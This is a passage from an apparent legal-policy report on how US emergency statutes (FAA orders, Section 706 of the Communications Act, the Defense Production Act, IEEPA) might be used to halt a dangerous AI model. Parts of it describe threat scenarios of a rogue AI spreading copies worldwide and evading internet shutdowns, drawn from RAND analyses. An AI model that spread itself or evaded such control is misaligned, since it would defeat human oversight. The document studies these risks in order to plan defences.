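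China grounded its fleet the next day, and Europe's regulator followed on March 12. The FAA was still defending the aircraft's safety while dozens of other regulators grounded it, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported. President Trump announced the American grounding himself on March 13. Boeing said it had recommended suspending the whole fleet, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*.

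The FAA had the same emergency power after the first crash, so the law did not cause the delay. Officials wrongly judged that better instructions would be enough. They needed less evidence to act in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 over Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day.

The repair determines how long a grounding lasts. Once the FAA had approved a way to inspect and secure the 737-9's panels, airlines could return the aircraft to service quickly. The 737 MAX needed revised flight-control software and new pilot training, and the FAA's review of the automated system took 20 months.

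### Why the orders rarely end in court

Under 49 U.S.C. § 46110, anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order can ask a federal court of appeals to review it within 60 days. Courts have read "order" broadly enough to include directives. The appeals court may suspend the order for good cause while it considers the case, and only the Supreme Court can review its decision. It must accept the FAA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Objectors therefore can't start by persuading a single trial judge to block the order, as Florida did against the CDC, and they have little room to argue that the danger was exaggerated.

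Operators also have commercial reasons not to sue. Few airlines want to defend flying an aircraft that regulators consider dangerous, and manufacturers often favor a pause. Boeing recommended grounding the MD-11 before the FAA required it (Broderick, 2025, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*). An operator who thinks the required repair is unnecessary can propose another method or a later deadline, and the FAA may accept the proposal if it provides an acceptable level of safety. For most airlines this is cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit.

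The FAA does much of the preparatory work for an emergency order through routine regulation. It has approved the aircraft's design, so it has a technical file and engineers who know the type. Owners register each aircraft, and airlines operate under certificates that the agency can suspend. Inspectors can easily tell whether a large jet is flying. When officials decide to act, they already know whom to notify and how to detect violations.

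Airlines can also usually replace the capacity they lose. MD-11s made up about 9 percent of UPS's fleet and 4 percent of FedEx's. UPS retired its MD-11s during the grounding, while FedEx plans to fly its own until 2032 and has ordered 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of their retirement, as BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported. The record is less reassuring for orders that would remove most of an industry's capacity. None of the groundings in the table did that, and when a defect turned up in about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, regulators looked for a way to keep them flying.

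### Rolling back the A320's software

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls and alerted operators on November 28 (Airbus, 2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers (EASA, 2026). American operators had to replace or modify the affected computers immediately, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025).

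Airlines could largely reverse the update on newer aircraft in a few hours between flights. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that some older aircraft needed different hardware. Aircraft with a safe version of the computer could keep flying. Airbus soon reported that the work was nearly complete, according to Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

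The rollback was quick because Airbus still had an earlier version that worked, and because airlines could tell which version each aircraft had. The replacement directive from EASA (2026) lists the faulty and acceptable versions by part number, as a regulator would for a bearing. Finding the problem took much longer than reversing it, and the directives came 29 days after the JetBlue incident.

Going back to older software can also bring back an older risk. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, specialists on a system-safety mailing list linked to a FlightGlobal article that said the faulty update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. One participant noted that EASA's emergency directive told operators to replace or modify the computer, not simply to install the previous software. An older version is a sensible fallback only if engineers know its remaining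 faults are tolerable.

### What the FAA could do about an AI system

Directives apply to aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, which include onboard equipment used to control flight. The FAA could therefore ground aircraft whose flight controls contained a faulty AI model, just as it acted on the A320's computers. It could not use a directive to stop the same model from answering questions on a phone or helping an airline schedule its crews.

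The emergency-order statute has broader wording. If an AI system were interfering with air traffic control, the FAA could keep aircraft on the ground and perhaps order airlines to disconnect the system. An order requiring the developer to shut the model down for everybody would be much harder to defend, because Congress gave the FAA this power for emergencies in air commerce. After the eviction case, a court would probably doubt that it also covered the general supply of AI services.

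A statute that only copied the FAA's power would work less well for general-purpose models. Such a model needs no federal approval before release, so officials have no certificate to suspend. State regulators, by contrast, can suspend a driverless car's permit, and some proposals would create licenses for powerful models. The government also has no register of everyone running a model. The provider of a hosted model knows its account holders, but nobody has a complete list of people with copies of an open-weight model.

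The FAA's first finding, that an unsafe condition exists, would also be harder to make for a model. Aviation has detailed design standards, and a broken part often leaves physical evidence. A model might give dangerous help in response to a few unusual prompts and behave well otherwise, and no comparable federal standard determines how much of this makes it unsafe. The second finding, that others of the same design probably share the defect, would be easy to make because every copy of a model has the same weights.

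A provider of a hosted model could do something like the A320 rollback within hours by sending users' requests to an earlier version. This would help if an update had introduced the problem, for instance by weakening the model's refusals. If the danger came from the model's capabilities, the earlier version might be nearly as capable, and competitors might offer models just as strong. Officials would then need to act against several companies at once, without the technical files that the FAA has on every aircraft type it certifies.

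## Section 706 of the Communications Act and wartime control of networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President some authority over the networks that connect people to a hosted model. It lets him close radio stations and wire networks in certain emergencies. Congress wrote it with broadcasters, telephones and telegraphs in mind, and officials and scholars disagree about whether it also covers the internet.

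### What the President may do

Section 706 is codified at 47 U.S.C. 606, and govinfo's *Title 47* has the full text. The conditions that trigger the president's powers vary by subsection.

| Subsection | When the President may use it | What he may do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Order carriers to put essential defense messages first |
| (b) Obstruction | Whenever he thinks the public interest requires it | Use the armed forces to stop people from forcibly obstructing communications in wartime |
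| (c) Radio | After proclaiming war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Suspend Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, close stations, remove their equipment, or let a government department run them |
| (d) Wire | After proclaiming a state or threat of war | The same for wire facilities |

Under subsections (c) and (d), the President must also judge the action necessary for national security or defense. He does not have to give owners notice or a hearing, so an order could take effect the day he signs it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain him.

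The radio power has the broadest trigger, and it would probably cover cell towers and satellite ground stations as well as broadcasters. It also lets the President close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, as almost any computer does, but only if they could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. Congress clarified this part in 1951 to deny enemies help with navigation.

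The wire power expires six months after the war or threat of war ends. The Communications Act lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution, but that check has probably been void since *INS v. Chadha*. The act also preserves its remaining provisions if a court strikes one down, so a court would probably remove Congress's check and leave the President's power intact. Congress would then have to pass a new statute to end the power early, and the President could veto it.

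Section 706 entitles owners to just compensation when the government uses or controls their facilities. The President sets the amount, and an owner who finds it too low can take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest of what is owed. The compensation clause does not mention facilities that the President merely closes. Their owners would have to rely on the Constitution, and the ruling on Virginia's cedar trees would count against them.

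A firm that willfully disobeys an order under Section 706 faces a fine of up to $5,000, which is small for a large company. Individuals can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### From telegraph lines to the internet

A 1912 law let the President close radio stations in war, public peril or disaster. Congress passed a separate resolution for telephones and telegraphs in July 1918. Within a week, President Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the country's systems and put the Postmaster General in charge. South Dakota objected when the Postmaster General raised rates for calls within the state. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court sided with the federal government and refused to consider whether the President had abused his discretion. The government returned the systems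 to their owners that summer.

The 1918 authority lapsed, and the 1934 act gave the President power to close radio stations but not wire facilities. The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the FCC ordered most amateur radio operators off the air. Two days later President Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations. Commercial stations mostly kept broadcasting. An early Justice Department opinion had concluded that the President could regulate what a station transmitted abroad instead of closing it.

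Roosevelt had no equivalent power over the telephone network. A congressional committee noted this gap in a report on govinfo, and Congress added subsection (d) on January 26, 1942, 50 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, although only one member had voted against entering the war. In 1947 Congress declared that, for purposes of section 706, the war and the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 were over.

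Section 706 drew little attention until 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a cybersecurity bill. It would have let the President declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics called it an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President broader power over networks and that their bill would limit it. After Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests in January 2011, the sponsors reintroduced their bill with an explicit ban on shutting down the internet. Neither version became law.

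Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, also thought a President could use the wire power against the internet, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. A later bill assumed the same danger. It would have required votes from both parties in Congress to continue a shutdown beyond an initial period, normally 48 hours, and would have made the government compensate both network providers and their customers, according to Rep. Eshoo's office's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*. Subsection (d) still has its 1942 wording in PolicyRisk's *Title 47*, a recent release of the code. No President has used the wire power against the internet, and much of the support for the broad reading has come from people who wanted to limit the power and so had reason to emphasize how far it might go.

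### The cellular shutdown procedure

Officials can also cut off communications without invoking section 706. In August 2011 the San Francisco area's transit agency turned off cell service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, then asked the Department of Homeland Security for Standard Operating Procedure 303, a secret protocol for shutting down and restoring wireless service in a crisis.

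A federal communications office approved the protocol on March 9, 2006, according to EPIC. One purpose of the protocol is to stop people from detonating bombs by phone. Midpage (2015), a legal research service, describes the shutdowns as voluntary, which suggests the protocol relies on the carriers' cooperation.

When DHS failed to release the protocol, EPIC sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and DHS produced a heavily redacted copy during the case. A district judge ruled for EPIC, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the ruling in February 2015. According to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), the court held that DHS could withhold records whose release might endanger lives in an emergency, without identifying who would be in danger. EPIC (2015) noted that DHS might still have to release parts of the protocol.

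The ruling was about access to a document, so the court did not decide whether the government may compel a shutdown or what subsection (d) covers. *Dakota Central* does not answer those questions either, because it concerned the 1918 resolution. The debate over the internet has therefore depended mainly on the statute's text and history.

### The war trigger and the 2026 conflict with Iran

Subsection (d) requires the President to proclaim a war or threat of war, but it does not require Congress to declare war. The conflict with Iran could plausibly have met this condition. The United States began hostilities on February 28, 2026, and on May 1 President Trump told Congress that they had "terminated" (Axios, *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). In July he notified Congress of new strikes (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*, 2026).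 Congress had not authorized the war when Just Security published *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*.

Trump does not appear to have issued a proclamation under section 706 over Iran. He did use the conflict to justify other measures, including support for the fossil fuel industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Uses Iran War to Justify Ramming Through Policy Changes* (2026). In the main communications dispute, Trump and FCC chair Brendan Carr threatened to revoke television stations' licenses over their coverage of the war, and four former Republican FCC officials called Carr's threats unconstitutional, according to TV Technology's *Ex-FCC Republicans Urge Congress to Step In Over ‘Unfit’ Carr*.

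In late November David Frum, a writer at *The Atlantic* and former speechwriter for President George W. Bush, warned that Trump's emergency powers over communications were so broad that "he could take over the internet", according to Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026). Frum's example was a President taking over radio stations during a hurricane to tell people where to find safety. The radio power would cover that, because a natural disaster can trigger it. Taking over the internet's cables would require the wire power, which a President can use only after proclaiming that there is a war or a threat of war.

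This requirement would be a serious obstacle in an AI emergency. If a foreign government attacked American systems with AI, the President could probably proclaim a threat of war, and after *Dakota Central* a court would be reluctant to second-guess him. A proclamation would be harder to justify against an AI system that no government controlled. Officials might not know at first which situation they faced. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior national security officials found they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

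### Whether the wire power covers an AI service

Even after a valid proclamation, the President could close only a "facility or station for wire communication". *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by "wire, cable, or other like connection". The definition also covers the facilities, equipment and services "incidental to such transmission", such as those for receiving, forwarding and delivering messages. The current definition, in 47 U.S.C. 153, has the same core wording.

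The broad reading takes these words literally. Internet traffic consists of signals that travel through cables, so a provider's cables and routers are facilities for wire communication. A data center also receives and forwards messages, and a model's programming interface, through which other software sends it requests, accepts text and returns a reply. On this view, a government lawyer could call the provider's network, the data center and the interface parts of a wire communication system.

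The narrow reading relies on Congress's purpose in 1942, which was to replace a lapsed power over telephones and telegraphs. Subsection (d) lets the President suspend the FCC's rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress had in mind facilities the FCC regulated. It also lets him remove a facility's "apparatus and equipment", which makes sense for a telephone exchange but not for a software interface. The word "incidental" also creates a problem for the broad reading, because the definition covers services that are incidental to transmission. When someone asks a model to write a program, the transmission is incidental to the computing.

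Courts have dealt with a related question in disputes over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Communications Act distinguishes a telecommunications service, which carries a customer's messages unchanged, from an information service, which offers the ability to generate, store or process information. In 2005 the Supreme Court let the FCC treat cable internet access as an information service. In *Restoring the Federal Communications Commission's Legal Authority to Oversee the Broadband Market*, Sohn (2020) urged the FCC to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service. The FCC did so in 2024, but the federal appeals court in Cincinnati rejected the change in January 2025.

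This classification matters for the priority power in subsection (a), which applies only to carriers subject to the act. It doesn't settle the scope of subsection (d), which refers to "wire communication" and mentions neither type of service. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), which the FCC lost on other grounds, Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire, so an information service can still use wire facilities.

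The broad reading of Section 706 is strongest for internet providers' cables and routers. In a data center, it is reasonable for the network connections but doubtful for the servers that run a model. It is weakest for the programming interface. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably require clearer authority before letting a President use a 1942 telephone provision to shut down the AI industry, although judges might be more deferential in wartime.

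### What closing the network would do

Closing networks would stop most people from using a hosted model, but it would also cut off many hospitals, payment systems and emergency responders that depend on the same connections. The model and any copies people had already downloaded could keep running, the model on its own servers.

Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined this problem for an extreme case, an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three ways to shut down the internet:

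- **Routing.** Large networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest networks withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would have to control nearly all of those networks, and most of them are probably abroad.
- **Domain names.** Computers look up the numerical address behind a website's name in a directory that depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organizations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States. If they all stopped, stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day. An AI could avoid the directory altogether by using numerical addresses.
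- **Physical links.** Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest sites and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest could move through private links and satellites.

Vermeer concluded that these methods might slow an AI's spread or make it harder for its copies to coordinate. None would remove it, and people would have to find and delete the remaining copies without the internet. His analysis is preliminary and rests on assumptions about what a very capable AI could do, not on tests. Subsection (d) is also limited to facilities within the jurisdiction of the United States, so the President could not use it to command a network in Germany or the root-server operators in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

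In 2026, Iran's government cut off internet access on the day the American attack began and kept most of the country offline for 88 days. *Planning for the Next Iranian Internet Blackout* (O’Neil, 2026) reports that the blackout halted online commerce and separated people from relatives abroad. Years of unreliable access had taught Iranians ways around such restrictions.

A narrower order would do less damage. Since subsection (d) covers "any" wire facility, the President could try to close only one data center's connections. That would stop outsiders from using a model hosted there, but the center's other customers would lose service, and the provider might run another copy elsewhere. On the broad reading, the President could also order the removal of the center's equipment, including the servers that run the model. Removing them would stop that copy, but the government would first have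 to persuade a court that a server doing a model's computing is part of a facility for wire communication.

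## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) explicitly covers services and facilities, so a government lawyer could argue that it reaches the servers behind an AI model without having to call them part of a telephone network. Congress passed it in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to let the President direct private industry for national defense. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the President give companies orders, Title III lets the President finance them, and Title VII contains definitions and general provisions.

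Presidents normally use the act to make companies produce something sooner or in larger quantities. A shutdown requires making them stop, and the closest precedent is a wartime order that closed most of the country's gold mines.

### Priorities and allocations

Section 101 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. One, the priorities power, lets him require a company to put a contract he considers necessary for national defense ahead of its other work. It also lets him make a company accept such a contract if he finds it capable of the job. Employment contracts are exempt.

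The allocations power is broader. The President may direct where materials, services and facilities go, and on what terms, whenever he thinks national defense requires it. During the Korean War, for example, the government divided aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Congress added "services" to the allocations clause only in 1991, and without that word the clause would be much harder to apply to cloud computing.

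Neither power requires a declared emergency. The act defines national defense broadly, to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An AI model that was helping intruders break into electric utilities would plausibly fall within that definition even in peacetime.

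The main restriction on section 101 is that the President may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the normal market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Congress added this subsection in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953, when it ended most government control of the civilian economy.

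A President can make these findings quickly. Donald Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. Five days later he found, in a single sentence of an executive order, that medical resources such as protective equipment and ventilators met both conditions. The same order gave the health secretary power to control their distribution.

### Information, penalties and lawsuits

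Title VII lets the President obtain any information he considers necessary to administer or enforce the act. Early in an AI emergency, officials could use this power to demand a developer's test results or ask a cloud company which customers were running a particular model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. The fine would matter little to a large company, but its managers would care about the risk of prison. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

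Section 707 of the act also protects anyone who complies with an order from liability for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later declares the order invalid. A cloud company that dropped a customer under such an order could use this as a defense if the customer sued for breach of contract, so it would have much less reason to wait for a court ruling before complying.

Title VII also lets competitors, with the President's approval, make voluntary agreements that help national defense, and it gives them a defense against antitrust claims. AI developers could in principle use such an agreement to withdraw similar models together, although none would have to join.

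### Closing the gold mines

During the Second World War, the War Production Board directed American industry partly through "limitation orders", which cut or stopped civilian production. One ended passenger car manufacturing in February 1942. Another, L-208, issued on October 8 of that year, closed the gold mines.

The government had tried milder measures first, according to the Supreme Court's account on FindLaw. In 1941 copper, other nonferrous metals and the machinery to mine them were in short supply, so officials gave essential mines high priority for equipment and eventually put gold mines last. By March 1942 the gold mines that later sued had only the machinery and supplies they already held. Then the copper mines ran short of skilled workers, having lost some to the draft and others to better wages elsewhere, and the only reserve of skilled miners was in the gold mines.

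L-208 required operators of nonessential gold mines to begin closing immediately. After seven days they could not break new ore, and after sixty they could do little more than keep the mine safe and the equipment in repair. The Board exempted the smallest mines and let owners appeal if the order caused them exceptional hardship. It did not seize mines or assign miners to other jobs. It hoped the miners would move to the copper mines, but few did.

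The order remained in force for almost 33 months, until June 30, 1945. The owners' allies in Congress could not get it lifted. Two 1943 House bills aimed at the order never got out of committee. Another bill, to protect the owners from their creditors, passed the Senate but stalled in a House committee. After the war, individual senators repeatedly blocked a vote on a compensation bill by objecting to it. In 1952 Congress passed a narrower act that let the owners sue even though the time limit had expired.

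The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, ruled that L-208 was arbitrary and that six companies deserved compensation. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The companies argued that earlier priority rules had already kept scarce equipment away from them, so closing the mines saved nothing. Justice Harold Burton answered that L-208 also stopped them from using equipment they already had.

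The mine owners also argued that the Board's real aim was to move workers, which it had no authority to order. Burton accepted that this had been a dominant consideration but held that the Board could lawfully consider how its orders on materials would affect the supply of labor. Since the government had never occupied or used the mines, the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation, and the government owed them no compensation.

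*Central Eureka* would help the government defend a shutdown against claims for compensation, but it is weaker support for the power to order one. The first suit against the government came in 1950, five years after L-208 ended, so no court had to decide whether to stop the order while it was in force. The Court was also judging a wartime decision about a real shortage.

Chief Judge Marvin Jones's dissent in the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* addressed the question of authority more directly. He would have denied the owners compensation, but he conceded that the paragraph directing the mines to close was invalid because the statute did not authorize it. He thought the next two paragraphs, which barred the mines from using critical materials, were a proper use of the allocation power and would have closed the mines anyway. On this view, the government could withhold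 the materials an industry needed to operate even though it could not order the industry to close.

### What the 1950 act kept

The allocations clause in the 1950 act repeats much of the wording of the wartime statute behind L-208. Congress let the act's powers to requisition property and control prices and wages lapse in 1953. The current text forbids wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution, and it does not authorize the President to ration gasoline among classes of users without Congress's approval.

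The President therefore has no general power under the act to declare an industry nonessential and close it. To control a civilian market, he would have to find that defense needed something scarce in that market. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, however, the Commerce Department can use the allocations power to issue a "directive" that requires a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or that prohibits the use of selected materials, services or facilities. The same rules reserve allocations for cases in which priority orders would be insufficient or would severely disrupt the economy.

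Officials can use the act to forbid production, at least where this frees scarce resources for defense. It is much less clear whether they can use it to stop something merely because it is dangerous, and there is little case law to settle the point. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, found that the government had barely used the allocations power since the Korean War.

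### The act and AI companies

The first major use of the act on AI came in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked Title VII to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was preparing to enforce the requirement in January 2024. The reports could have alerted officials to a dangerous test result, but the order gave them no power to keep the model off the market. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

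The Pentagon threatened to use the act much more forcefully in February 2026. Its contract with Anthropic barred the use of the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) noted that Amodei had repeatedly expressed ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

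Rozenshtein assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and argued that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded. The government could clearly demand priority access to the same Claude that other customers already used. Officials regularly place orders of this kind, including for software, and the two sides were not arguing about priority access.

A demand for Claude without the contract's restrictions would be harder to judge. The government could argue that it wanted the same model weights on different terms, and that the act lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy was part of the service and that it sold no version of Claude without one. The Commerce Department's rules partly support Anthropic. Unless the department directs otherwise, a supplier may refuse a priority order for an item it does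 not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

Baker noted that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for products the companies do not ordinarily make, but he thought Congress would have had to clearly authorize this. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, considered neither side's case "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocations clause arguably favored the government.

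The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Government lawyers could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to support. The FBI had relied on a law that only fills procedural gaps, so the DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are protected speech, a question the courts have not settled.

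An order to stop running a model would avoid much of this dispute, since the company would not have to build or sell anything. The company could still raise its free-speech argument and invoke the major questions doctrine. On that doctrine, Rozenshtein observed that the DPA explicitly authorizes some economic compulsion, but the government's case gets harder as its demands move away from priority access to existing products.

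The threat of using the act could be useful to the government even without a win in court. Baker has written that the mere availability of a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. Officials who wanted a model withdrawn could use the act this way, and a developer that expected a long legal fight might give in. Anthropic did not give in. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label was hard to reconcile with a claim that national defense depended on Claude.

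### Withholding computing from one model

Suppose criminals are using a hosted model to attack power companies, and its developer refuses to withdraw it. The model runs on servers rented from several cloud companies, and the President wants an allocation order that forbids those companies to supply it with computing power.

Under a standing executive order from 2012, the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine in writing that protecting the power grid in this way was necessary for national defense. The Commerce Secretary would then issue a directive to the cloud companies. They could cut off the developer within hours, and section 707 would protect them if the developer sued. Commerce could also forbid the developer to run the model on its own servers, since L-208 barred mines from using equipment they already had.

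The hardest step would be the finding for civilian markets, which would have to state that large-scale computing was scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs could not be met without serious disruption to the civilian supply. The President would be acting because the model was dangerous, and the model would not have left any military program short of computing, though computing may well be scarce when the order goes out. The developer could ask why the government had taken computing from only one customer if the shortage was real.

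Government lawyers would probably argue that no such finding was necessary. Cutting off one customer does not control "general distribution", and the restriction mentions only a "material", while the act's energy provisions refer to "materials, services, and facilities". Computing on a rented server is more naturally a service than a material. This is a reasonable reading of the text, although Trump's 2020 order on medical supplies assumed that control over a material's distribution extended to "applicable services".

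Even without the finding, the order would have to be an allocation, which ordinarily means dividing a limited supply among competing uses. L-208 met that description because the Board wanted the gold mines' equipment and workers for other mines. A ban on one model would free some servers, but nobody in the government would be waiting to use them. A court could conclude that the President was using a law about supply to regulate safety, as the Supreme Court concluded that the CDC was using a law about disease to regulate evictions.

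The government would have a better case if it really needed the capacity, for instance to repair the damaged grid. It could then place priority orders that filled the cloud companies' servers and displaced other customers. It would have to pay for the computing, and priority orders alone would not require the companies to displace the dangerous model first.

Bullock expected Anthropic to respond to an order in February by complying under protest and immediately seeking a temporary restraining order. A developer cut off from its servers would probably do the same. If it lost in court, it would have a hard time recovering its lost revenue under *Central Eureka*, because the government would not have taken possession of anything. The directive would also have little effect on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

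### When the act expires

Congress has always given the act an expiry date and has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. It has also let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and Congress later made the renewal retroactive. The act lapsed again in autumn 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a November law revived it until January 30, 2026. Congress later extended it to September 30.

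A stopgap spending law then changed that date to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90–6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370–48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day. In early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap to March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), but Congress had not yet agreed on one.

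A longer renewal has broad support but has not become law. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the act to September 2031. It would also allow the President to use Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A President facing an AI emergency could meet this condition by declaring a national emergency. The bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

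The President has meanwhile kept using the act to finance industry. On October 22 Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defense and invoked Title III, which allows financial incentives for oil projects, pipelines and fuel storage, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries under an expanding definition of national defense. A President who read "national defense" that broadly could easily apply it to AI, but he could not use Title III to make a company stop.

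If Congress lets the act lapse again, the President will lose the power to issue new priority or allocation orders until Congress restores it. Section 707's protection for companies and the provision for voluntary agreements would remain in force, because Congress exempted both from the expiry date.

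## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Unlike the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" dealings he considers a threat. It has no expiry date, and an order under it can take effect the day he signs it. But it covers only foreign threats and foreign property, and it exempts personal communications and trade in information. Largely because of those exemptions, judges stopped the government from shutting down TikTok in 2020.

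### From threat to order

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (50 U.S.C. § 1701) requires the President to declare a national emergency before using its powers. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely foreign in origin, to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The President can use the powers only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

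The next section of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, lets the president regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest", as long as the person or the property is subject to American jurisdiction. Since 2001 the act has also let him block property while an investigation is still under way. If someone sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the other side.

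In practice, these orders mostly bind the American companies that deal with the target, such as its bank or cloud provider. A company that complies in good faith is protected from lawsuits, much as under section 707 of the Defense Production Act. One that disobeys faces a civil penalty of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

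The President must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately after acting, but does not need its approval. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists. They are more willing to consider whether an order stays within the powers Congress granted, so most lawsuits concern the order's scope.

### The exceptions for communication and information

The 1977 act barred the President from regulating personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which added an exception for informational materials. In 1994 Congress extended the exception to information in any "format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

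The President may not regulate any of this "directly or indirectly". The exception does not cover information that falls under the espionage laws. It also excludes some information whose export the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons or terrorism. This second exclusion refers to two export-control provisions that Congress repealed in 2018, so its current scope is uncertain.

### WeChat and TikTok in 2020

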